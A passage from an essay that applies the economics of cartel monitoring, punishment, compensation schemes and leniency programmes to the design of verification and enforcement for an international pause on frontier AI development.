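At 0.45, the first term of the inequality is 0.99 and the second only subtracts from it, so even a permanent price war would not deter cheating. A longer war is a harsher punishment, but it also lowers the value of the cooperation that cheating puts at risk, because innocent firms have to fight these wars too. More patience can help, but if bad luck produces the signal half the time or more, no amount of it can sustain the agreement.

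The theory suggests two ways to reduce the cost, and the first is to ask members for less restraint. Green and Porter cite a result that the best cartel of this kind gives up some profit in normal times, because when members are less tempted to cheat, fewer and shorter price wars are enough to deter them. This strengthens the earlier case for a speed limit on AI when monitoring is poor.

The other is to punish only the suspect. Ellison's slides cite a 1994 result by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin, who showed that in many settings the members can avoid a general price war by shifting market share away from the firm that appears to have cheated. To do this they need evidence about who cheated, which a fall in the market price does not provide. Monitoring that points to a particular country or company would help a pause in the same way, because the others could respond to that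 party without all resuming the race.

### The railroad cartel that counted cars

The best-known historical test involves the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast in the 1880s, when such agreements were still legal in the United States. The railroads hired a consultant, Albert Fink, who paid men to count the cars leaving Chicago (Ellison 2022, lecture). Each car had its railroad's name painted on the side, so the members knew one another's shipments almost exactly. But they could not see whether a railroad had secretly given a shipper a rate below the official one.

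Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the railroads had switched between collusion and competition. He rejected the hypothesis that they never switched and that ordinary shifts in market conditions explained the price movements. The average rate was about 28 cents per hundred pounds of grain when the railroads cooperated and 16 cents during price wars. These wars took up about 28% of the 328 weeks. One began when the rate fell from 35 cents to 16 in a single week, which is hard to explain by a change in costs.

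Two price levels fit Green and Porter's theory, but they would also fit a cartel that kept collapsing. A harder test is whether price wars followed signs of possible cheating. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, found "some support" for this. A war was more likely to start after one railroad had carried an unusually large share of the grain, but the result was only marginally significant and was based on only 8 to 11 price wars.

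The estimated triggers were also too weak to deter cheating. Ellison estimated that a railroad could gain about 10% in market share by cheating while raising the probability of a price war by only a few per cent, so it should have cheated. The data contain hints that some railroads did. Perhaps Fink was too reluctant to declare a price war, or perhaps he was watching for something that the surviving records don't capture. *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2009) later added grain-market shocks, which Porter had left out, and linked the cartel's instability to the unexpected ones.

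A railroad cartel with an almost perfect count of its members' shipments spent more than a quarter of its time in price wars and probably still suffered some cheating. Its members could count the cars but could not see the terms their rivals gave shippers. The parties to an AI pause could face a similar problem if they can count the chips in a data centre but are unsure what the chips are computing.

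### What outsiders can see of a clandestine project

Verification means measures that let one party check that another is complying. For a pause, much of it would rely on indirect signs, and each of these has innocent explanations:

| Sign | Suspicious pattern | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | A buyer acquires or rents more than its declared work needs | Growing demand for existing AI services |
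| Power use | A data centre draws more electricity than its declared work should | Inefficient equipment |
| Data centres | A large site appears that nobody has declared | Ordinary cloud computing, or another industry |
| Staff | Leading researchers join the same employer and stop publishing | A start-up doing permitted work |
| Model releases | A model improves more than its developer's declared work can explain | A better way of using an older model |

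Baker, a researcher at RAND, and four co-authors examined the more visible end of the problem. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider uses of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. They divide the task into checking that declared work is what its owner says it is, and checking that there is no undeclared work, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. They think states could eventually do both with six largely independent layers of verification:

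- security features inside the chips
- devices that monitor data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

Satellite images and public information could supplement other verification methods. Each layer, if fully developed, could in principle verify compliance on its own, so verification need not fail when one layer does.

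That conclusion is about what states could build. Baker and colleagues wrote when many of the technologies did not exist or had not been seriously tested. They expected that a determined violator could probably get around the three hardware layers until research made substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people were closer to ready because they need little new technology, but their effectiveness was unclear. How well a whistleblower programme works, for instance, depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

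Small-scale research is much harder to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s (high-end AI chips) to develop. Scher calls computing clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". They are more than a hundred times smaller than the projects Baker and colleagues consider. Ideas that researchers have not yet tested leave even less evidence.

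This gap matters somewhat less than one might think from the numbers. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, so a project trying to advance the frontier would have to test its ideas on more chips, which would make it easier to detect. It would also need people with rare skills. Scher thinks a reasonable estimate is that tens of thousands of people have relevant expertise, few enough for inspectors to concentrate on. But AI systems may soon do most AI research, and copies of a model are harder to find than people. AI systems could also make a small project much more productive.

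Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to verify research restrictions includes search warrants, AI review of research code, and auditors who work full-time inside high-risk organisations. Some are not ready to use, and Scher allows that others may prove undesirable. Several would intrude on the privacy of innocent researchers. The catalogue also includes measures that discourage research without detecting it. Scher's informal guess is that making the restricted research a crime might cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. Scher calls this guess speculative, but it illustrates how a rule can work fairly well without catching every violation.

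Stigler thought that a cartel with weak policing could either set its price only a little above the competitive level or limit the agreement to areas it could police. He also gave "directions of research" as an example of something rivals would struggle to collude on, because they would have no clear best policy to agree on. On this reasoning, a pause should start with large training runs, which inspectors can count and measure, and should not depend on a complete ban on research.

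However, a cap on large runs would gradually become less effective for the reason Carlsmith gave, so Scher wants limits on research as well. That seems right for a pause meant to last many years, provided its members don't assume they can verify the research limits as reliably as the cap. Limits that inspectors can only partly check may still slow progress, but members should expect some prohibited research to continue and set the cap on computing power low enough to allow for it.

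### Why an alarm should lead to an inspection

Suppose the parties have a good monitoring system. It raises an alarm in 90% of the cases where a member is cheating and in only 5% of the cases where it is complying. Suppose also that they initially believe there is a 2% chance that a given member is cheating. Out of 1,000 such cases:

- 20 members are cheating, and the system flags 18 of them
- 980 members are complying, and the system flags 49 of them.

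Of the 67 alarms, 18 are real, so an alarm means cheating about 27% of the time. Most alarms are false, even though the system is quite accurate, because honest members far outnumber cheats.

The result depends heavily on the initial belief. A government that initially put the chance of cheating at 20% would raise it to 82% after the same alarm. Two governments could therefore see the same evidence and sincerely disagree about whether a rival had broken the pause. A party that already wanted to leave would also have a reason to exaggerate the evidence, much as Stigler's buyers invented offers they had never received.

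Suppose that a pause has six members, all honest, and that the system checks each one every month. It has a 26% chance of flagging at least one of them in any given month. If the members responded to every alarm by going back to full-speed development, a false alarm would end the pause after about four months on average.

An inspection can separate most real alarms from false ones. Suppose inspectors have the same error rates as the monitoring system and make their mistakes independently of it. If they also find signs of cheating, the probability of guilt rises from 27% to about 87%. If they find nothing, it falls to about 4%. If members punish only when the monitoring system and the inspectors both find signs of cheating, an agreement among the six honest members would collapse by mistake about once every five and a half years instead of once every four months. The chance of catching a real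 cheat in a given month would fall only from 90% to 81%.

The assumption of independence matters because inspectors who only looked again at the same power readings might repeat the original mistake and make everyone more confident for no good reason. They would do better to visit the site, examine its records and talk to the staff. Even a weak signal can justify that kind of check. Scher argues that polygraphs could give investigators a reason to look further, even though scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening.

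The firms in Green and Porter's model punish one another on ambiguous evidence because they have no way to investigate. They can also recover from a price war. After ten weeks of low rates, the railroads could raise their prices again. Ten weeks of racing on AI would leave behind more capable models and new knowledge of how to build them, even if everyone then agreed to stop. A false alarm could therefore do permanent damage to a pause, so its members have a stronger reason than a cartel's members to investigate before they retaliate.

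Inspections must still carry consequences, or a member could cheat and hope to explain the alarm away. Baker and colleagues suggest that if a member refuses access, the parties could presume it is violating the agreement, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal itself a violation. Inspections also have to be quick. In the earlier example where each hidden month added 1% to the chance of a decisive lead, the others had four months in total to respond, so an inspection that took three months to arrange would use up most of that time.

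Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever used this power. Such a demand is close to a public accusation, and governments may hesitate to make one when the evidence is only 27% likely to be right. An AI agreement might avoid some of this reluctance by making inspections automatic after certain alarms, so that no government has to accuse another first.

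## How lasting cartels audited members and punished cheats

Once inspectors confirm a violation, the other members of an agreement have to decide how to respond. Cartels often faced that decision, and economists have compared enough of them to identify which practices were associated with lasting longer.

### What ended real cartels

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed a wide range of cartel studies. The average cartel lasted between 3.7 and 10 years, depending on the study, but many collapsed within a year, and the De Beers diamond cartel went a century before its first breakdown. The review also covered case studies of 19 industries, with 50 cartel episodes in total. New producers from outside ended just over a third of the episodes, disputes over terms ended about a quarter, wars ended 15%, legal action ended a little over 10%, and cheating ended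 three of the 50.

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7.

| What ended the cartel | Cartels | Share | Average life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust investigation | 49 | 60% | 7.8 years |
| A member's application for amnesty | 17 | 21% | 10.3 years |
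| Growth of producers outside the cartel | 7 | 9% | 6.4 years |
| Cheating | 6 | 7% | 7.7 years |
| Unknown | 2 | 2% | 4.5 years |

These figures only partly refute the view, held by many economists since Stigler, that cheating is the main threat to a cartel. Prosecutors ended most of the 81 cartels before anything else could, and cheating ended six of the 13 known to have collapsed without their help. Applying for amnesty also betrays the other members, and if those cases count as defection, defection ended 23 of the 81 cartels, or 28%. In older studies that group cheating with disagreement among members, the two together account for between 24% and 59% of breakdowns.

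Researchers also know mostly about the cartels that somebody discovered. A conspiracy that collapses from cheating in its third month may never attract a prosecutor, and historians tend to choose cartels that lasted long enough to leave records. The evidence is therefore a poor guide to how often cheating ends an agreement early on. It does suggest that a cartel that survives its early years can withstand a good deal of cheating, and that outsiders and disputes over terms threaten it more. Members of a pause would have plenty to dispute, since they would have to revise any cap on computing power as algorithms improved.

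About a third of the 81 cartels had a compensation scheme, an agreed way for members that sold too much to make it up to those that sold too little. In any given year, these cartels were about 86% less likely than otherwise similar ones to break up of their own accord, which includes breakups through amnesty applications. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that "cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels." The 19% that had retaliated against a cheat were about four times as likely to break up.

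This does not prove that punishment destroys cartels. Members probably retaliate because the agreement is already in trouble, and setting up a compensation scheme takes some trust. The estimates also rest on only 32 breakups. The compensation result holds in every version of the analysis, but the punishment result weakens in several and loses statistical significance in one.

Cartels tended to break up more often when their members had reason to be impatient, much as the incentive constraint predicts. In one sample, a cartel was over three times as likely to break up if one of its members earned too little to pay the interest on its debts. Ordinary changes in market interest rates made no difference in that sample. But in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow (2015) studied more than 500 cartels that the US Department of Justice had prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and found more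 breakups when real interest rates were high. A developer close to running out of money would also be impatient, and so a poor partner in a pause.

### Scorecards, auditors and a court

About 80% of the 81 cartels exchanged figures on sales, production or prices so members could check on one another. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes how two of the best documented cartels did this.

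The citric acid cartel ran from 1991 to 1995. Its five members made about 60% of the world's supply, and each had a fixed share of sales based on its average over the previous three years. Every month they reported their sales to an executive at Roche, who assembled the figures and telephoned the results back. Independent Swiss auditors checked the reports. A company that sold more than its share in one year had to buy citric acid the next year from those that had sold less. In November 1991, the members calculated that the German firm Haarmann & Reimer had to buy 7,000 tons from the American firm Archer Daniels Midland (ADM).

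This cartel also split the work between two levels of staff. Senior executives, nicknamed "the masters", settled the broad terms, and "the sherpas" below them handled the monthly figures. Levenstein and Suslow think such a hierarchy helps a cartel adjust to new conditions without renegotiating the whole agreement.

In the lysine cartel, which fixed the market for a livestock feed additive, a manager at the Japanese firm Ajinomoto compiled monthly "scorecards" from sales figures that members phoned or mailed in. Members that sold more than their quota had to buy from those that sold less. At a meeting in 1994, an ADM executive said that if the company could count on its 67,000 tons, "I frankly don't care what you sell it for." Members had little reason to worry about secret discounts under the quotas, because a member could not profit from winning extra customers.

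The vitamin A producers worked in much the same way but tried to correct overselling during the year. A member ahead of its quota had to slow its sales so that the others could catch up. If it was still substantially ahead at the end of the year, it bought vitamins from them.

The Sugar Institute, an association of American cane sugar refiners that operated from 1928 to 1936, relied more on talk. According to *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001), the refiners standardised their business practices so that a hidden price cut would stand out. They used meetings to decide whether a member had cheated, and the accused firm could defend itself with facts or arguments. Cheating occurred but brought only limited retaliation. The other refiners usually ignored it or matched the cheat's price, and then closed the loophole with a new rule.

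All of these systems had gaps. Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons of lysine, nearly 5% of its 1992 quota, from the cartel's auditors, and an internal memo included instructions to hide 1,000 tons in its business in Thailand. The larger sugar refiners blocked an exchange of sales data, and members sometimes withheld other statistics. However, Genesove and Mullin (1997), in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, found no sign that anyone had falsified them. An AI developer could similarly hide a training run by putting it on the books of a foreign subsidiary that the auditors never visit.

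### Why members reported their own sales honestly

The compensation schemes relied on figures that members reported themselves, so a member that had sold too much could save money by hiding it. Harrington and Skrzypacz show why honest reporting can still be each member's best choice.

In the example of the two chemical firms, Firm A gained $200 by secretly selling 40 units instead of 30. Suppose A must pay B $30 for every unit it sells above 30. Selling 40 then costs A $300, which leaves it $100 worse off and exactly covers what B lost from the lower price. At this rate, A loses money by overselling any amount. The International Steel Agreement of 1926 used a simple version of this scheme, in which countries paid $4 for each ton above their quota and received $2 for each ton below it.

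A member may still be tempted to sell 40 and report 30. If everyone knows how much the whole market bought, they will detect the lie at once. Suppose customers bought 1,000 tons and the members' reports add up to 960. The members know that somebody lied, but not who. If they would all abandon the cartel in response, a patient member will report truthfully.

Total demand usually varies, so total reported sales can be low even when every member reports honestly. The cartel can still deter underreporting by returning to competition with a small probability that rises as the total falls. Suppose the cartel's survival is worth $3,000 to A. Hiding one unit saves A $30, so it doesn't pay if each missing unit raises the chance of a breakdown by more than one percentage point. But if demand falls by ten units, there is then at least a 10% chance of a breakdown even though nobody cheated, which is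 why Harrington and Skrzypacz find that the scheme works only when demand is not too volatile.

Inspectors could get an unusually accurate total for the most advanced AI chips from the sales records of the few companies that design and make them. If the makers had shipped a million chips and the members of a pause had declared 960,000, inspectors would know that 40,000 were undeclared. They might also learn who had them, because chips, unlike tons of citric acid, can carry serial numbers. The check would be weaker in a country that makes its own chips and keeps its production figures secret.

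An earlier model, in *Collusion under Monitoring of Sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2004), shows why it matters that penalties fall on the firm that oversold. Members see one another's sales but not their prices, and total demand is fixed. Under these conditions, punishing every firm equally can't support any collusion, however patient the firms are, but payments from over-sellers to under-sellers can. Suppose two firms agree to start a price war whenever either one's market share exceeds 70%. If firm A cuts its price slightly, its own share becomes more likely to pass 70%, but firm B's becomes less likely to, by the same amount. The chance of a price war doesn't change, so the threat doesn't deter A from cutting its price.

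### Cheating that cartels let pass

Bernheim and Madsen (2014) point out in *Price Cutting and Business Stealing in Imperfect Cartels* that real cartels often caught a cheat and did nothing, whereas in standard theory members either don't cheat or suffer for it when the others find out. The paper cites a survey of 22 European rulings in which nine cartels had frequent disputes and deviations and only six ran smoothly. For about half the citric acid cartel's life, its members suspected one firm, Jungbunzlauer, of undercutting them. They held special sessions about it but apparently never changed the agreement in response. The lysine cartel discussed low European prices throughout 1993 and 1994 and eventually suspended sales briefly to push prices back up, with no recorded penalty for those responsible.

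Their explanation starts with firms that are patient enough to sustain some collusion but not perfect collusion. Each firm has a home market that it can serve more easily than its rivals can. The cartel has a high official price and a lower floor price, which may be unspoken. If a firm charges the floor price at home, rivals leave its customers alone. If it charges more, a rival may undercut it and take some of them, and the cartel lets this pass as long as the rival's price stays above the floor. A rival that takes customers by charging the floor price or less is punished harshly. The members know that the temptation to undercut the official price is too strong for everyone to respect it all the time, so they reserve punishment for violations of the floor, which they can enforce.

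A pause could also use two thresholds. Inspectors might treat a training run slightly over the cap as a matter for correction, and one at twice the cap as a breach. But members would soon learn how much excess was tolerated, and some would drift up to that limit. If overruns of up to 10% have no consequences, the parties should set the cap low enough that everyone could safely exceed it by 10%. A pause has less room for tolerance than a cartel because AI progress is so hard to reverse.

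### Why a price war is a poor threat

Retaliation must be both sufficient and credible (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013, *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*). The cheat must lose more from it than they gained by cheating, and the other members must want to carry it out when the time comes. A return to open competition often isn't credible because it hurts the punishers too.

Suppose firm A can gain $200 by cheating for a month, and firm B threatens to respond with a two-month price war. The war would cut A's profit from $1,800 to $1,600 a month. With a monthly discount factor of 0.95, A would lose about $370, which is enough to deter it. But the war would also cost B $200 a month. After the first month, both firms would be better off calling off the second, so B has good reason to accept an apology. If A foresees this, it expects to lose only $190, which is less than the $200 it gains by cheating.

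A price war hurts the cartel members who wage it as well as the cheat, so they are tempted to call it off. Economists call this the problem of renegotiation. Sometimes the fear that letting one offence go would invite others is enough to keep the war going. Levenstein and Suslow found that successful cartels mostly avoided the problem by concentrating on making cheating easy to detect. When members of the bromine cartel broke the rules, the firms usually negotiated a payment from one to another.

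For a pause, the equivalent of a price war is a resumed race. The threat to resume racing is least credible from the parties that believe in the pause most. A government that sees a 30% chance of catastrophe in a renewed race would have to run that risk itself to punish a violator, and a rival that knows this may doubt that it would. The most likely violator, a party that thinks the danger is mostly hype, also has less to fear from the race.

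The others might still start racing again, out of fear of falling behind rather than to punish anyone. That makes the threat more believable than it first appears, but not useful, because a frightened government cannot easily match its response to the size of the violation and would find it hard to stop once the violator had apologised.

### Penalties aimed at the violator

A pause therefore needs penalties that hurt the violator much more than they hurt everyone else.

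| Penalty | What it takes from the violator | Cost to those who impose it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resumed race | The benefits of the pause | As high as for the violator, or higher | Members may not carry it out |
| Loss of chips or cloud access | The means to continue | Lost sales for the suppliers | Chips already in hand keep working |
| Fines | Money | Very low | Too small against a decisive lead |
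| Deletion of models trained in breach | The main product of the violation | Low | Hidden copies, and what the staff learned |

In the thermal fax paper cartel, Mitsubishi tried to punish other sellers that would not charge the recommended price by refusing to supply them. Cutting off an AI developer's computing power would also make its next violation harder. This penalty works best against developers that rent it, because a cloud company can shut out a customer quickly. It would take longer to affect a project that had stockpiled chips before breaking the pause.

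A fine must be larger than the gain from cheating, because some cheats won't be caught. In the earlier examples a party earned 16 a month by cheating and 10 by complying, so six months of undetected cheating earn it an extra 36. If there is a 60% chance that the others catch it, the fine must be at least 36 ÷ 0.6 = 60. Members could pay a deposit of that size in advance, so nobody would have to collect from a violator that refuses to pay or has gone bankrupt. But a decisive lead would be worth more than any deposit a company could afford.

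Deletion is meant to take away what the cheat gained. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, delete face recognition algorithms developed from users' photos. A frontier model would be harder to eliminate, since a copy fits on a few storage drives and the people who trained it would remember what worked. A cut in computing power complements deletion, because a team that remembers how to build the model still needs chips to build it again.

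The cartels' compensation schemes offer a gentler model for handling small overruns. Suppose each developer may use 100 units of computing power a quarter, and one uses 110 because it misjudged a training run. Its allowance for the next quarter could be cut to 85. The lysine cartel would have given the withheld units to other members, which kept total sales at the planned level. A pause should cancel those units instead, because giving them to rivals would speed up the rivals' work.

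These penalties work only while the other members can still impose them. Before the First World War, the American company Dow Chemical agreed with a cartel of German bromine producers to leave certain markets to the Germans. Once the war stopped the Germans from exporting, and so from retaliating, Dow began to sell in those markets. A developer with a decisive lead would likewise be able to break a moratorium without facing retaliation.

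### Outside evaluators as auditors

AI's closest equivalent to the cartels' Swiss auditors is a group of six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given them employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

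In November OpenAI followed, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisation to delay publication.

The White House has set a broader and vaguer requirement. Its Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September. Under the accord, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters listed them in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know the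 standards.

People with this kind of access could check a good deal about pace. Someone working inside Anthropic could plausibly confirm that the company had kept to its pretraining delay and its 14-day wait. They could compare computing records with the company's declarations and talk to the engineers who ran the jobs. Outsiders can do hardly any of this from satellite images or power bills.

Evaluators would find it much harder to say whether the company as a whole had slowed down. The citric acid auditors checked one number, tons sold, against a quota all members had accepted. AI companies have no agreed quota for pace, and a developer can put off a training run while its researchers carry on with experiments. An evaluator also sees only the places and systems it can access. It could miss a project in an affiliate, and it learns nothing about a rival that has admitted no evaluators. All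 six companies in the White House accord are American, so the accord includes no foreign rivals.

Redactions and delays matter more in reports on a pause than in ordinary safety reports. Each participant wants to know quickly whether its rivals are complying, and a late report delays the detection of cheating. Redactions can also hide important evidence from outside readers. In its October review of Anthropic's risk report, METR wrote that examples withheld from the public version had led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

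Several European cartels shared compliance data without revealing everything else by sending their members' individual figures to Fides, a trust company in Zurich, which returned only totals. An AI moratorium could use an auditor that examines each developer's records in confidence and tells the others only whether that developer stayed within the limit and, if not, by how much it went over. Companies would have to give up the power to delay these findings. It would also help if the auditor answered to all the members, as bank examiners answer to the regulator, and did not depend on the company it audits for access.

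### Producers outside the agreement

Competition from outsiders ended more of the cartels in the case studies than anything else did, and even perfect auditing of the members would not have stopped it. China's share of the world market for vitamin B6 rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel's members gave up their agreement the next year. Monsanto refused to join the cartel in methionine, another feed additive, and grew until the members had little influence over the price.

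Of the 81 international cartels, 36% tried to keep outsiders out, for example by refusing to license technology, buying up rivals or starting price wars aimed at a single newcomer. Members of the electrical carbon cartel refused to sell graphite to an East German competitor after reunification and undercut its prices with every customer. *Predation and its Rate of Return*, a study of American sugar refining before the First World War, found that price wars against entrants happened only when they cost the dominant firm relatively little, and that they were probably meant to discourage new factories.

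Fighting outsiders may not have worked well. Levenstein and Suslow's estimates suggest that cartels that did so were about twice as likely to break up as those that did not, though the figure is imprecise and the text of their study describes the opposite effect. As with punishment, the cartels that fought hardest were probably those already in danger.

Members of a pause could deny outsiders advanced chips, cloud access and the details of their best models, much as the carbon cartel did with graphite. Their only equivalent of a price war is racing, which would defeat the purpose of the pause. They could instead let the outsider in, as some shipping cartels did with newcomers. A promising AI developer might join if the terms left it room to catch up. But each new member would need auditing, and late joiners may hold out for better terms.

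How long the members have before an outsider catches up depends on how far behind the outsider is and how fast the frontier moves. Suppose an outsider is 18 months behind and advances at the leaders' pre-pause speed. It would catch up in 18 months if the members halted completely, and in 36 if they continued at half speed. If export controls halved the outsider's speed, it would need 36 months to catch up under a complete halt and would never catch up under the half-speed limit.

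## How amnesty for the first to report breaks a conspiracy

Auditors can miss work that a member keeps off its books, as the lysine cartel's auditors did at Ajinomoto. The people who hide the work know about it from the start, and leniency gives them a reason to tell the authorities.

Spagnolo, in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, explains why amnesty works better against a conspiracy than against a lone offender. A burglar working alone can avoid witnesses, but cartel members have to coordinate and check one another's sales, so each ends up with evidence against the rest. Prosecutors badly need that evidence because, according to *Regulating Collusion* (Chassang and Ortner, 2022), American courts in practice expect proof that the firms communicated, and public information such as odd price patterns rarely provides it.

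### The American and European rules

The US Department of Justice first offered amnesty to cartel members in 1978. A firm that confessed before an investigation began could escape prosecution, but prosecutors decided case by case. The programme drew about one application a year and did not uncover a single international cartel, according to the department's *Cornerstones of an Effective Leniency Program*.

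In 1993 the US Department of Justice made amnesty automatic for the first firm to report if no investigation was under way. It also allowed a firm to qualify after an investigation had begun, and it protected employees who cooperated. Applications rose to more than one a month, according to the department's *Status Report*. Penalties rose in the same period, so the new rules may not explain the whole increase. The European Commission's first programme, in 1996, left applicants unsure of what they would get. After the Commission made immunity for the first reporter almost automatic in 2002, applications rose about tenfold.

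| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| First firm to report | No criminal charges | No fine |
| Later firms | No leniency, though a court may reduce the sentence of a firm that cooperates | 30–50% off the fine for the next firm, 20–30% for the one after, up to 20% for the rest |
| Firms that cannot get full immunity | Any that coerced others, and the clear leader or originator | Any that coerced others, though they can still get a reduction |
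| Individuals | Can apply on their own | The programme covers companies only |

To get immunity under the US Department of Justice's *7-3.000*, the chapter of its manual on criminal antitrust enforcement, a company must report promptly once it discovers the violation, confess as a company, cooperate until the investigation ends and do its best to compensate the victims. In September 2025 officials signalled that they might also require applicants to testify before a grand jury and at trial (Hockeimer, Broz and colleagues, *In Recent Comments DOJ Antitrust Division Signals No Special Treatment*, 2025). In Europe, a firm that has destroyed or concealed evidence can't get immunity, according to Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025). An applicant must also leave the cartel at once, unless the European Commission asks it to stay so that the other members don't suspect an inspection is coming.

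A firm that finds signs of a cartel may need weeks to work out what happened, so it can ask for a marker, which holds its place in the queue while it investigates. In the United States it has to identify itself, the industry and the general nature of the conduct, and no other firm can get a marker for the same conspiracy in the meantime. The Commission grants markers at its discretion. In September 2026 Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the Department of Justice, urged companies to seek a marker before finishing their internal investigations, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026).

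The Commission rewards later reporters because it usually needs their evidence too. According to WilmerHale's *Disincentives to Leniency* (2018), the first applicant's evidence is rarely enough on its own to support a fine. Reporting first is still worth a great deal. In the European trucks cartel, MAN reported first and avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion, while Daimler, Iveco and Volvo/Renault got only reductions (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, 2026).

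### Two conspirators deciding whether to talk

Suppose two conspirators each face a fine of 100 and a 20% chance of being caught if neither reports. Continuing the conspiracy is worth 30 to each. If both stay silent, each can expect 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 10. The first to report pays no fine but gives up the 30, and the other pays the full fine. If both report, each has an even chance of being first, so each can expect to lose 50.

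| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | A 10, B 10 | A −100, B 0 |
| **A reports** | A 0, B −100 | A −50, B −50 |

Amnesty does not make reporting attractive here. A member who trusts its partner gets 10 from silence and nothing from reporting. But trust now matters, because the worst outcome is to stay silent while the partner talks. If A thinks that B will report with probability r, silence is worth 10(1 − r) − 100r and reporting is worth −50r. Silence is at least as good only if

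10 − 110r ≥ −50r, or r ≤ 1/6.

Without the amnesty, a member that reported would simply hand itself a fine of 100, so neither would need to worry about the other.

A reward can break the silence without any distrust. If the first reporter receives more than 10, reporting is better whatever the partner does. A smaller reward still makes the partners more nervous, as do several other changes:

| Change to the example | Value of mutual silence | Highest r at which silence pays |
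|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 16.7% |
| Reward of 5 for the first reporter | 10 | 8.7% |
| Detection chance of 25% | 5 | 9.1% |
| Fine of 200, detection chance of 10% | 10 | 9.1% |
| No chance of detection | 30 | 37.5% |
| Half off the fine for the second reporter | 10 | 28.6% |

The row with a fine of 200 shows the effect of distrust alone. The expected fine is still 20, so staying silent is worth as much as before, but each member has much more to lose if its partner reports first.

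Spagnolo considers this effect the main advantage of leniency. A conspiracy has to be profitable, and each member must also prefer staying in it to betraying it. In the example, the authority would need a fine of 150 to make the conspiracy unprofitable by fines alone. With amnesty, a fine of 100 can be enough if the partners doubt each other. Spagnolo therefore favours giving the whole benefit to the first reporter, and proposes a reward paid out of the other members' fines. The last row of the table shows how the European reductions can weaken the effect, since a conspirator who can still get half off the fine by reporting second has less reason to hurry.

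The row with no detection shows why amnesty cannot replace inspections. In the European Union's *Roundtable on challenges and co-ordination of leniency programmes* (2018), the European Commission also warns that firms may prefer to keep quiet if they think authorities cannot find cartels by themselves.

### How amnesty can help the conspirators

Amnesty also lowers the penalties that conspirators expect to pay. *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003) models a program in which every firm that cooperates gets a reduced fine, even after an investigation has begun. Cartel members can agree in advance to collude until the authority reviews their industry, confess together, and then resume colluding.

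Their formulas show how large the effect could be. With the payoffs from the earlier examples, firms get 10 a period for colluding, 16 for cheating and 4 for competing, and the discount factor is 0.95. The full fine is 60, and a review has a 50% chance of ending in conviction if nobody confesses. A chance of review above 34% per period is then enough to prevent the cartel without leniency, but it would have to be at least 90% if everyone who confesses gets full immunity.

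An authority that reviewed the industry half the time would thus create a cartel by offering the amnesty. An authority that reviewed it only 10% of the time could not prevent the cartel with or without the amnesty, but the amnesty would at least bring a confession at each review. The members would confess only if the chance of conviction without their help was above about 19%. Motta and Polo conclude that leniency is worthwhile when the authority lacks the resources to deter cartels outright, but useless when it has so few that nobody fears conviction.

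Limiting immunity to the first reporter reduces this danger. The two conspirators in the earlier game would each lose 50 on average if they planned to confess together. Motta and Polo also find that amnesty has no effect unless it is open to firms already under investigation. Spagnolo attributes this result to their assumption that a firm that cheats on its cartel no longer risks conviction for having belonged to it. In reality, such a firm can still be fined, so it has a reason to report.

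Repeat offenders can exploit even an amnesty limited to the first reporter. More generous terms make silence harder to sustain, but if the terms are generous enough, firms can profit by colluding and reporting repeatedly, a trade-off that Chen and Rey (2013) study in *On the Design of Leniency Programs*. Suppose two conspirators each earn 30 in each round before one of them reports, and they take turns reporting. Each pays a fine of 100 every second round, so each loses 20 a round on average. With a fine of only 50, each would gain 5. Each would also gain 5 if the fine stayed at 100 and the reporter received a reward of 50.

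In this example, taking turns is profitable whenever the fine minus the reward is less than the 60 that the two earn together. Spagnolo's safeguard is to keep the reward below the fines on the other members, so that a group can't make money from the reward. That is only enough if the members also lose what the conspiracy earned. It isn't clear how often firms exploit leniency this way. The FREE Policy Brief *The Issue of Repeat Cartel Offences* leaves open whether leniency has prevented repeat offences or firms have learned to use it strategically.

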